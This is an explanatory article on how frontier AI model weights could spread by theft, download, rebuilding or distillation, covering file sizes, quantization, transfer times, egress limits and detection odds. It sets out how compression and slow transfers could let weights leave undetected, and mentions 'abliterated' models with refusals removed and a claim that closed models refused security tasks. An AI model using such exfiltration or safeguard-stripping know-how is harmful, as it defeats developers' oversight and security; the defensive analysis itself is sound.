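# Model size and proliferation risk: the cost of copying, running and rebuilding frontier AI models

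## How an AI model spreads, and what has to be estimated

A finished large AI model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a file of numbers. Computing those numbers takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money, but copying them takes only storage and a network connection, and the copy performs exactly as well as the original. Proliferation, a term borrowed from arms control, means the spread of an AI capability to actors outside the control of its developer or a government. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable of their time. The security staff who guard a model's file and the officials who write rules about publishing it need to estimate how easily it could spread, and nearly every estimate they can make depends on the model's size.

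### Weights, training and inference

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical values, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. Software splits a user's text into tokens, which are somewhat shorter than an English word on average. The computer then uses the weights in many layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

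Training is the search for good weights. The weights start as random values. The developer's software takes a passage of text, has the model predict each next token, measures the error, and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced it. The software adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process with more passages, covering trillions of tokens. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the software gives the model tasks and adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, which does not change the weights.

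Engineers count both kinds of work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. During inference each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token costs roughly 2 FLOP per parameter. Training costs roughly 6, because tracing the error back through the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction did. With N parameters in use and D tokens, the usual rules of thumb are

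$$\text{training} \approx 6 \times N \times D \qquad \text{inference} \approx 2 \times N \times D$$

Training therefore takes only about three times as much compute per token as use does. The totals differ much more because of D, the number of training tokens. A developer has to process the whole training text once before the model is useful, while a user processes only the tokens each job needs. If a model with 49 billion parameters in use is trained on 10 trillion tokens, training needs about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A job of a million tokens needs about 10¹⁷ FLOP, some thirty million times less. The rule also leaves out failed runs, data and salaries, all of which the developer pays for.

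### The example model

The 49 billion figure comes from Mistral Large 4, a real model used in the worked examples throughout. The French company Mistral opened a preview of it on 6 October 2026. It published the weights on 29 October on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). Anyone may now download them, so every theft in the worked examples is hypothetical. A closed model would be a more natural target, but the developers of the leading closed models do not publish those models' sizes.

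Mistral (2026) lists Large 4 at 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones, plus a separate component of 1.6 billion for reading images. There are two counts because Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses only four of them at each step, together with one expert that is always on. A routing component chooses the four again for each token. Since the next token may need a different four, whoever runs the model has to keep all 128 loaded. Total parameters therefore determine how much memory and storage a copy needs, and active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes.

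Reports disagree on the number of active parameters. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* (Mistral's nickname for the model) gave 49 billion at the preview. According to Cornelißen, the figures differ because 49 billion parameters are active in the body of the network, and 52 billion are active if one includes the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final numbers into probabilities. The gap is about 6 percent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties, so the worked examples use 49 billion.

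Training this model took far more hardware than running it does. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips (Lautier, *Mistral Large 4*), while a compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). That is 950 training chips for every chip in the smallest official set-up. The ratio slightly overstates the gap, because four chips can serve only a limited number of users at once and the examples in Mistral's own model card all use eight, according to News.at. Users without their own chips can pay Mistral $0.70 per million tokens read and $2.10 per million written, so a job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs about 18 cents.

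Large 4 is an imperfect stand-in for the leading closed models. Lautier ranks it fifth among models with published weights on a general index of ability, and Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* calls the cluster that trained it extremely small. If the leading closed developers spend more on training, the example understates what a thief of their weights would save. File size is easier to correct for, because a reader who believes a closed model has 5 trillion parameters can multiply Large 4's file size by about five.

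### Open weights, closed weights and accounts

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for download, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them and sells access through an online service. According to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*, many Chinese models are open-weight, while the top American ones tend to be closed. Mistral's Large 4 was in effect closed for its first three weeks. The company still keeps some of its work closed, as News.at reports that selected partners, such as the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, get a specialised variant.

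Someone with an account on a closed service can use a model's capabilities without possessing the model. The provider sees the requests and can refuse them or close the account. CBS News reports that Anthropic recently found people using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned the accounts and reported them. Journal du Net reports that Mistral also monitored access during the preview of Large 4 and planned to block malicious requests automatically.

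This control is imprecise and also restricts well-meaning users. Mistral says that its model solved 93 percent of Cybench, a set of security exercises, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work, ITPro reports. The comparison comes from a competitor and is weak evidence of what the closed models could do, but it shows how far a provider can hold back an ability that its model may well have. The provider keeps this control only while it has the sole copy of the weights. Once others have them, the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", according to a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, as reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

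### Four routes to a capability

A provider can lose control of a capability when someone copies the model's weights, either by stealing or by downloading them. Someone can also rebuild the capability without the weights, by training a model of similar ability from scratch or through distillation.

**Theft.** An intruder or a disloyal employee takes the weights from the machines that hold them. The thief avoids the cost of training and needs only suitable hardware and the skill to set the model up, but misses any improvements made after the theft. Between preview and release, Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and by the company's figures its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work at a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 percent. Someone who had stolen the weights on 6 October would have held a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral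 gave away on the 29th. That difference matters to a commercial rival, but hardly to someone who wants a single dangerous ability and finds it in the stolen copy.

**Download.** The developer releases the same file willingly, usually with conditions. Mistral's licence lets anyone modify Large 4 and build it into products, but requires a separate agreement from those who resell access to it as a service. A court can enforce that requirement against a company, but nothing in the file prevents a violation. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, meaning that somebody has removed its refusals. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that search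 term, though this counts listings rather than distinct original models.

A developer cannot take back model weights once it has published them. Pierre Stock, a vice president at Mistral, told Journal du Net that this is an advantage for customers, because cutting off access is much harder once copies of the weights are all over the internet. It is also much harder to cut off users whom Mistral would not have chosen.

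**Training from scratch.** A sufficiently well-equipped organisation can build a model of similar ability without anything from the original developer. Mistral, for example, says it trained Large 4 from scratch. The model scores 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 40 percent for GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai. It trails GLM-5.3 by a point on Artificial Analysis's broader coding index, and Cornelißen judges that it remains behind the best open Chinese models overall. Because a rebuilt model can roughly match an existing one on some tasks and fall short on others, an estimator has to define "similar ability" before estimating what it costs to reach.

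In **distillation**, an imitator collects outputs from an existing model and trains another model on them, so that the new model acquires some of the original's abilities. The imitator needs an account but not the original's weights. A provider that detects a distillation campaign can revoke access by closing the accounts behind it, but the imitator keeps the outputs it has already collected.

None of the four routes is harmful in itself. Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that a system's risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, not on openness alone. An estimate of proliferation covers only who could have the capability, how soon and at what cost.

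### The quantities, and the question of size

| Quantity | What mainly determines it | Where it bears |
|---|---|---|
| File size | Total parameters and the bits used to store each one (the precision) | Theft, download |
| Transfer time | File size, and the speed or limit of the connection | Theft above all |
| Hardware to run a copy | Total parameters for memory, active parameters for speed | Anyone who holds weights |
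| Cost of a rebuild from scratch | Active parameters, amount of training text, price of computing, staff | Training from scratch |
| Cost of a rebuild from outputs | Number and price of the outputs, and the training of the imitator | Distillation |

Each of these also needs a rate of change. Chips get cheaper, connections get faster, and developers find ways to get the same ability from fewer parameters or less training. The three extra weeks on Large 4 raised its coding score by 13 points without changing its parameter count, so a file of the same size now holds a more capable model. An estimate without a date soon becomes wrong, nearly always by making proliferation look harder than it is.

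A larger model should spread less easily because it is harder to move and run, but stealing it also saves a thief more training compute. A model with ten times the parameters makes a file ten times as large, which takes ten times as long to move over the same connection and ten times the memory to run. If its developer also trains it on ten times as much text, the formula 6 × N × D gives a hundredfold increase in training compute. Transfer time and memory then grow in proportion to the model's size, while the training compute the thief avoids grows with the square of its size. This would make the larger model the better target, provided that the thief can run it at all.

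How much that proviso matters depends on the thief. Size can stop a person with a good desktop computer from running a model. Lautier finds that no Mac on sale, not even a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes, has enough memory for the official version of Large 4. A government or a company with a data center that needs forty chips instead of four just has to spend more. Defenders can also make size matter more by setting an outflow limit, a cap on how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. A larger file then takes longer to remove, which gives defenders more time to notice.

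In mixture-of-experts models, file size is less closely tied to the training compute a thief saves. Large 4 stores about 21 parameters for each one it uses on a given token. A conventional model that used all of its 49 billion parameters for every token would take about the same compute to train on the same text and have a file one twenty-first the size, though it would probably be less capable. Two models that save a thief the same training cost can therefore differ twentyfold in how much data the thief must copy, and a total such as "one trillion parameters" is not enough to determine which is the better target.

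The size of the original model doesn't directly hinder people who rebuild it, because they choose the size of their own model. Mistral already offers Mistral Small 4, which also has 128 experts with four active per token but only 119 billion parameters in total, about a ninth of Large 4. Lautier reports that the company has announced another family of small models, including one meant for laptops.

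## Working out how large the file is

Anyone can read the size of a published model off its download page, which lists each file in bytes. An analyst has to calculate it for a closed model, for a model whose weights have yet to appear, or for a compressed version that nobody has made yet. The formula is

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{total parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Precision is the number of bits per parameter, and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. At the traditional precision of 16 bits, the 1.05 trillion parameters of Mistral Large 4 take up 2.1 terabytes (TB). At 8 bits they take up 1.05 TB, and at 4 bits they take up 525 gigabytes (GB). The separate component for reading images adds only about 3 GB at 16 bits.

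### What the file contains and what it leaves out

The formula uses total parameters because a working copy needs every expert, not only the few used for a given token. Some other parameters take up space but are not used in multiplication. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026), a paper on running 4-bit models, describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026. The model has 125 billion language-model parameters and a table of 51 billion more, in which the software looks up entries for short runs of tokens. The 125 billion seems to exclude the table, because the experts alone have about 121 billion parameters, going by their listed dimensions and assuming the usual three matrices per expert. If so, the file holds about 40 percent more parameters than the headline 125 billion.

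The weights can't be run without some much smaller files. One is the tokenizer, which matches pieces of text to numbers. Kimi K3, the largest model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 entries, according to the company's description of the model, *Kimi K3*. A configuration file describes the architecture, such as the number and order of the layers, and inference code carries out the calculation. Free inference code already exists for common architectures, but Kimi K3 has an unusual one. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists two kinds of attention layer (the part that relates each token to earlier ones), experts that work on a compressed version of the data, and extra connections between distant layers. Someone who had only the weights would have to work all of this out. Moonshot's users don't have to, because the company published a technical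 report and three pieces of its infrastructure software with the weights, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

To work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, a model also needs software that runs its commands and returns the results. This software can be simple. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports testing its V4-Pro model on programming tasks with only a command line and a file editor. V4-Pro scored 67.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an older edition of the command-line test, against 68.5 for Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. So for programming work, a competent user without the developer's own agent software would not be delayed for long.

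### How quantization works

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the software takes a group of weights and divides the largest absolute value by 7 to get a step size, called the scale. It then rounds each weight to a whole number of steps, from −7 to 7, and stores that number. If the largest weight in the group is −0.70, the step is 0.1. A weight of 0.42 is 4.2 steps, so the software stores 4 and later reads it back as 0.4. The same method with 8 bits allows whole numbers from −127 to 127, while 2 bits allow only −1, 0 and 1.

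| Original weight | Read back at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.419 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| −0.13 | −0.132 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.072 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −0.700 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

A single large weight can make the other weights in its group less accurate. If this group also contained a weight of 7.0, the 4-bit step would be 1.0, and the first three weights would all round to zero. Software therefore uses small groups, each with its own scale. MXFP4, a common 4-bit format, has groups of 32 weights and spaces its permitted values more closely near zero, where most weights lie.

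The scales also take up space. An 8-bit scale for every 32 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, and *Integer-Exact Microscaling* lists standard MXFP4 at 4.25 bits. At that size per weight, Large 4 would need 558 GB instead of 525 GB.

### How much quality is lost

Developers treat 8 bits as close to lossless. DeepSeek's training system, for example, already calculates with 8-bit weights while the model is still learning.

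At 4 bits, the loss of accuracy depends on which weights are rounded. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* reports that rounding nearly all of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's large matrices raised the model's measured error by 9.6 or 11.8 percent, depending on the rounding rule. The error changed by only +0.2 or −0.9 percent when rounding was limited to the experts that the routing component chooses among. Those experts hold almost all the parameters outside the lookup table. Leaving the other 4 billion or so at 16 bits adds only about 6 GB to some 66 GB, so there is little reason to round them. This result covers one model, and a small average change in error can hide larger losses on particular tasks.

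Many "4-bit" models therefore store only some of their weights at 4 bits. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used a 4-bit copy of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. Only the routed experts in that copy are at 4 bits, while the attention layers, shared experts and output layer stay at 16 bits.

Such a mixture would bring Large 4's file to about 587 GB, 12 percent more than the simple formula gives for 4 bits. The model has 1,050 billion parameters and uses 52 billion per token, counting the embeddings and output layer. The 124 experts not used for a given token hold the other 998 billion, or about 8 billion each. All 128 experts therefore hold about 1,030 billion parameters, and the always-active parts hold the remaining 20 billion. The experts take up 547 GB at 4.25 bits per parameter, and the rest takes up 40 GB at 16 bits.

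Quality losses grow quickly below 4 bits per parameter. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a leading compression method for ordinary inference deteriorated sharply below about 2 bits per parameter on a small model, although a thief willing to repair the model afterwards can compress it further.

### Models whose original is already at 4 bits

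Several developers now train their models to work at 4 bits, a practice called quantization-aware training. In DeepSeek's version, the software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. At each step it rounds the expert weights to 4 bits, runs the model with the rounded values and measures the error. It then uses the error to correct the master copy, so the model learns weights that still work after rounding.

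Some developers train their models to work with 4-bit parameters, so the 4-bit file is the original and users lose no quality by choosing it. DeepSeek does this for V4-Pro in the later stages of training, and NVIDIA lists the resulting model with its experts at 4 bits and its other parameters at 8. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 this way from the first stage after its initial training on text. K3's smaller predecessor from January 2026 uses 4-bit whole numbers, according to *Kimi K2.5*, a set of notes on that model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.5 TB at 4.25 bits each, while an analyst who assumed 16 bits would expect 5.6 TB.

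A developer may hold the same model in files of different sizes. A 32-bit master copy of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 6.4 TB, while the version that serves users takes up roughly 850 GB. A thief who wants to run the model needs only the smaller file, so an estimate of theft risk should start from the size of the smallest version that works well.

### Estimating the size of a closed model

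To produce a token, a chip has to read the active weights from its memory and multiply with them. A model with fewer active parameters is therefore faster and cheaper to run, so outsiders can try to estimate a model's size from its speed and price.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has published the best-known estimates of this kind. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its predecessors. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modelled how quickly and cheaply Nvidia H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. A version about an eighth of the size matched GPT-4o's speed and price. He assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion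 parameters, so he estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion. He said this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

The error can be larger for file size, because speed and price mostly reflect active parameters. Erdil's calculation assumes that GPT-4o has the same ratio of active to total parameters as GPT-4, but this ratio varies among later models. Large 4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both use about 49 billion parameters per token, but V4-Pro has about 50% more parameters in total.

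Even estimates of active parameters can be far off. When Kimi K3 was available only as an online service, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that it had 50 billion active parameters. Moonshot then published the weights and the actual figure, 104 billion. The error was this large even though the model's total parameter count and number of experts were already public, which is more than outsiders know about most closed models.

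Prices also change for reasons unrelated to size. *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti) found that among models of known size, larger ones tend to cost more. But a developer can add a large markup, or sell at a loss to win customers. DemandSphere (2026), which tracks model prices, listed Large 4 at $4.18 per million tokens written, with a half-price offer for the first two weeks. A size estimate that assumed price was proportional to size would have doubled when the offer ended.

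A newer method estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can reproduce. Skills such as reasoning can improve without more parameters, but a fact like the founding year of a minor museum can't be deduced, so it has to be stored. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open-weight models of known size on up to 1,400 factual questions. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and Li used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models. The method has an advantage over price for estimating file size, because factual knowledge in mixture-of-experts models follows total parameters more closely than active ones.

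Small differences in accuracy, however, produce large differences in estimated size. At 16 points per factor of ten, a model that scores three points higher is estimated to be more than 50 percent larger. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Refusals also distort the results. The estimate is 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.6 trillion for the older Opus 4.6, a gap Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often.

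Li's first version had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, an independent replication, found that Li's code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which the replicators did not trust either. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers that had caused the scoring problem and removes 89 doubtful questions, but it still has only two models of known size to guide its estimates above a trillion parameters.

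The two approaches also disagree. Li's first version gave GPT-4o 720 billion parameters, more than three times Erdil's figure. For GPT-5.5, Li's interval covers a factor of ten and the unknown precision adds a factor of four, so the file could be anything from 0.75 TB (1.5 trillion parameters at 4 bits) to 30 TB (15.1 trillion at 16 bits). Testing the model's output is unlikely to reveal the precision. Li cites work by Cai and colleagues in which statistical tests of a model's text failed to detect quantization about half the time. Estimates for closed models can distinguish a file of hundreds of gigabytes from one of tens of terabytes, but they are too rough for setting a precise limit. The developer knows the model's actual size and should use that instead.

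### From GPT-3 to the trillion-parameter open models

OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. Erdil puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 1.8 trillion, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Models then seemed to get smaller. By late 2024 the best open-weight models had 70 to 405 billion parameters, and Erdil estimated the leading closed ones at 200 to 400 billion.

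He attributes the reversal mainly to the cost of running models. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer can use the same amount to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Research by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 had already shown that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Once ChatGPT had attracted huge numbers of users, developers had another reason to shrink their models, because a smaller model costs less for every token it produces. They also used distillation to transfer large models' abilities to small ones. Reasoning models increased the incentive to shrink, since they may write ten tokens of working for every token the user sees.

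Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last. He gave about an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. It is still unclear whether he was right about closed models, because Li's interval for GPT-5 runs from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion parameters. Open-weight models have clearly grown again.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | File at 16 bits | File at 4 bits | Source for parameters |
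|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 350 GB | 88 GB | Erdil |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB | Erdil |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 1.3 TB | 336 GB | *Reading Between the Dots* |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2.0 TB | 500 GB | *Reading Between the Dots* |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 568 GB | 142 GB | *DeepSeek-V4* |
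| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.2 TB | 800 GB | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Moonshot AI |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | 2.1 TB | 525 GB | Mistral |

The file sizes come from the simple formula, which doesn't account for scales or mixed precision. Published parameter counts can also change slightly. DeepSeek listed the preview of V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and the August release at 1.7 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis.

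Unlike GPT-3, the new very large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters but uses only a quarter as many per token. Mixture-of-experts designs have let developers build larger files without a matching rise in the cost of each token, so the economic pressure Erdil described now does less to keep files small.

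A small model can come close to a large one in a particular skill while being much worse at recalling facts. At its highest reasoning setting, V4-Flash scores 79.0 percent on a set of software repairs, against 80.6 percent for V4-Pro, which is more than five times its size. On a test of factual recall, V4-Flash scores 34.1 percent and V4-Pro scores 57.9 percent.

### Common mistakes

Mistaking a model's active parameter count for its total leads to an underestimate of the file size. An analyst who took Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters as the total and assumed 16 bits per parameter would expect a 208 GB file, about a seventh of the real size, and would think the model far easier to move and store than it is.

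Assuming 16 bits per parameter for a model that works at 4 overestimates the file size, which is more dangerous for a defender than underestimating it. Suppose a security team limits outflow so that a 5.6 TB file would take 30 days to leave. If the file is really 1.5 TB, it can leave in eight days. A team that doesn't know which versions of its model exist should assume 4 bits until it has checked.

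Readers can also mistake a rumour for data once somebody has written it down. For *How many parameters does GPT-5 have?*, Bowdon (2025) had an AI research tool look for a decent estimate of the size of OpenAI's models, and it found only a passing claim in a medical preprint. Serious estimates also go out of date. Thompson, who publishes a table of model sizes, cites Li's first estimate for GPT-5.5 as a useful cross-reference and gives its interval, 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters. Li has since halved the central estimate of 9.7 trillion, so anyone who copied that number without the interval is using a figure Li has replaced.

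## Working out how long a copy takes to transfer

A file can't move faster than the connection carries it, so the shortest possible transfer time is the file's size divided by the connection's speed:

$$\text{seconds} = \frac{\text{bytes} \times 8}{\text{bits per second}}$$

The 8 converts bytes, which measure file size, into bits, which are used for connection speed. Leaving it out makes a transfer look eight times faster than it is. At 16 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 is 2.1 TB, which takes about 4.7 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second and about 28 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

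| File | Size | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit | 10 gigabits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 at 4 bits | 525 GB | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Kimi K3 at 4.25 bits | 1.5 TB | 33 hours | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Large 4 at 16 bits | 2.1 TB | 47 hours | 4.7 hours | 28 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, highest estimate | 30 TB | 28 days | 67 hours | 6.7 hours |

The last row uses the top of Li's range for GPT-5.5, assuming 16 bits per parameter. Even a file that large could be copied overnight over a 10-gigabit link. Real transfers are slower because other traffic shares the connection and the receiving end may not keep up, but on an open link, doubling or tripling these times would stop only thieves who have very little time.

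### Limiting what can leave

At 500 words to a page and six bytes to a word, the 2.1 TB weight file is as large as 700 million pages of English. A cap of 10 GB a day would let more than three million pages out every day, but transferring the weights would take 210 days. The cap averages just under 1 megabit per second, about a thousandth of the capacity of a 1-gigabit link.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed limits of this kind for AI servers in February 2024, and the AI company Anthropic announced a version the following year. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, including more than 100 new security controls. Most of those it highlights follow established practice elsewhere, but it calls the limits on outgoing data, or "egress bandwidth controls", more experimental. They make unusually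 large transfers stand out, and security software can block them. Anthropic described the controls as preliminary. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker deep in its systems would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. To set the limits, staff had to learn what data normally leaves the company's systems, which also made them better at detecting intruders.

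Anthropic claims only that the controls make removing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, according to its February 2026 Risk Report. It does not claim that its protections at this level would stop the most capable state attackers or insiders with standing access to the weights.

Anthropic has also been looking at cutting some systems off from outside networks. In May 2026 its staff doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, according to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, they had built prototypes of key workflows under extreme security practices, and the company planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Staff used the prototypes mainly to test how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and put less effort into physical security. A model that serves customers must still send them its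 answers, so isolation can limit outbound traffic but cannot eliminate it.

### Popular services send out a lot of text

An outflow limit has to be high enough to let every legitimate answer through. OpenAI (2025) reported that its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, handled 6 billion tokens a minute, which is 8.6 trillion a day. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* dates the figure to October 2025 and reports twentyfold growth in two years.

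That total combines the tokens users send in with those the models write, and only the models' tokens have to be sent out. If models write a tenth of the total, at about four bytes per token, the API sends out 3.5 TB of text a day. A cap on the company's total outflow would have to be at least that high, which in principle would let through all of Large 4 in about 15 hours at 16 bits, or in under four hours at 4 bits.

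The one-tenth share is a guess, but an older figure for output alone supports the same conclusion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 600 GB. The API's traffic also rose twentyfold in two years, while the largest open-weight models grew about fourfold in parameters between 2024 and 2026. A total cap that rises with demand therefore gives less protection each year and protects the most popular models least.

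A defender can cap outbound data separately for each group of machines. If a hundred groups share the 3.5 TB a day equally, each can be capped at 35 GB a day, and an intruder confined to one group would need 60 days to remove the 2.1 TB file. The benefit disappears if the intruder can send data out through all the groups at once.

Defenders can also reduce the share of the outflow that an intruder can use. Software can check that everything leaving has the form of a normal answer, so that a thief cannot simply send the file. Anthropic is running a prototype of a stricter check, called inference verification, on its live service. It tests whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic so that it could detect tampering, and has so far found one harmless glitch this way.

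Brown and colleagues, whose paper on weight theft the preceding section drew on, consider a service with 100 million daily users and a model of 1.8 trillion parameters. That is about the size often assumed for GPT-4, and it takes up 3.6 TB at 16 bits. Their assumptions imply that an intruder could use at most 0.02 percent of the service's output to transfer the weights. How long a theft takes then depends mostly on what kind of output the service produces.

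| What an average user receives each day | Usable outflow per day, at most | Shortest time to remove 3.6 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days |
| The same, plus one image | 31 GB | 118 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 6 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 4 hours |

Raising the limit on outgoing data to allow video instead of only text shortens the transfer by a factor of nearly 40,000, far more than any plausible difference in model size would. Brown and colleagues suggest generating speech and images on other machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights need to send out only text and their limit can stay low.

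### The chance of finishing undetected

A slow transfer helps the defender only if someone notices it. Brown and colleagues combine the two in a simple model. The transfer takes T days, and on each day the defender has the same probability p of detecting it:

$$T = \frac{\text{file size}}{\text{compression factor} \times \text{usable outflow per day}} \qquad \text{chance of success} = (1-p)^T$$

The thief fails if the defender detects the transfer before it ends. The table below assumes a usable outflow of 10 GB a day for Large 4, which is an illustrative number and not Anthropic's or any other company's limit. The column for p = 1 percent is the main case, and the other columns show how much the results depend on p.

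| Version of Large 4 | Size | Days | Success at p = 0.1% | At p = 1% | At p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.1 TB | 210 | 81% | 12% | 0.002% |
| 4 bits | 525 GB | 52.5 | 95% | 59% | 7% |
| Compressed 14-fold from 16 bits | 150 GB | 15 | 99% | 86% | 46% |

If p is 1 percent, a security team that planned around the 16-bit file would estimate the thief's chance of success at about one in eight. But a thief who took the 4-bit version, which works nearly as well, would succeed more than half the time.

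When p is small, the chance of success is close to e^(−pT), so halving the outflow has almost the same effect as doubling the daily chance of detection. If p is 1 percent, the transfer has to last 229 days to hold the chance of success to 10 percent. For Large 4, that means limiting usable outflow to 9.2 GB a day if the thief takes the 16-bit file, 2.3 GB for the 4-bit file and 0.65 GB for the 14-fold compressed file.

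Nobody has good data on p. Brown and colleagues use 0.1 percent, assuming that attackers would adjust their activity to stay inconspicuous. At that value, even the 210-day transfer succeeds four times in five, and a cap of 10 GB a day achieves little.

Treating each day as an independent chance of detection can also overstate the defender's safety. Suppose that the team's monitoring either has a 2 percent chance per day of catching this kind of transfer or cannot detect it at all, and that both are equally likely. The average p is still 1 percent, but the thief's chance of going undetected for 210 days is 51 percent rather than 12 percent, because extra days don't help if the monitoring cannot detect the method. It is therefore worth testing whether the monitoring can detect a slow transfer at all before relying heavily on the number of days a transfer takes.

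Other simplifications make theft look easier than it is. The transfer model leaves out that a busier intruder is easier to spot, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out the computing work needed to compress a stolen AI model on the victim's own machines, which a defender might notice. The transfer model covers only theft over a network, and a person who carries a storage drive out of the building avoids the limit.

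### How far compression could shorten the transfer

The 14-fold compression in the table comes from Brown and colleagues' experiments. Ordinary quantization has to produce a model that runs well immediately, while a thief can accept a damaged model and retrain it after the transfer. In an earlier workshop paper, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika claimed compression of up to 16 times with little loss. The 2026 paper raises this to between 16 and 100 times.

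The researchers compressed two small models from Alibaba's Qwen team, retrained them and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Guessing scores about 25 percent on it.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8× | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14× | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28× | 48.4 |
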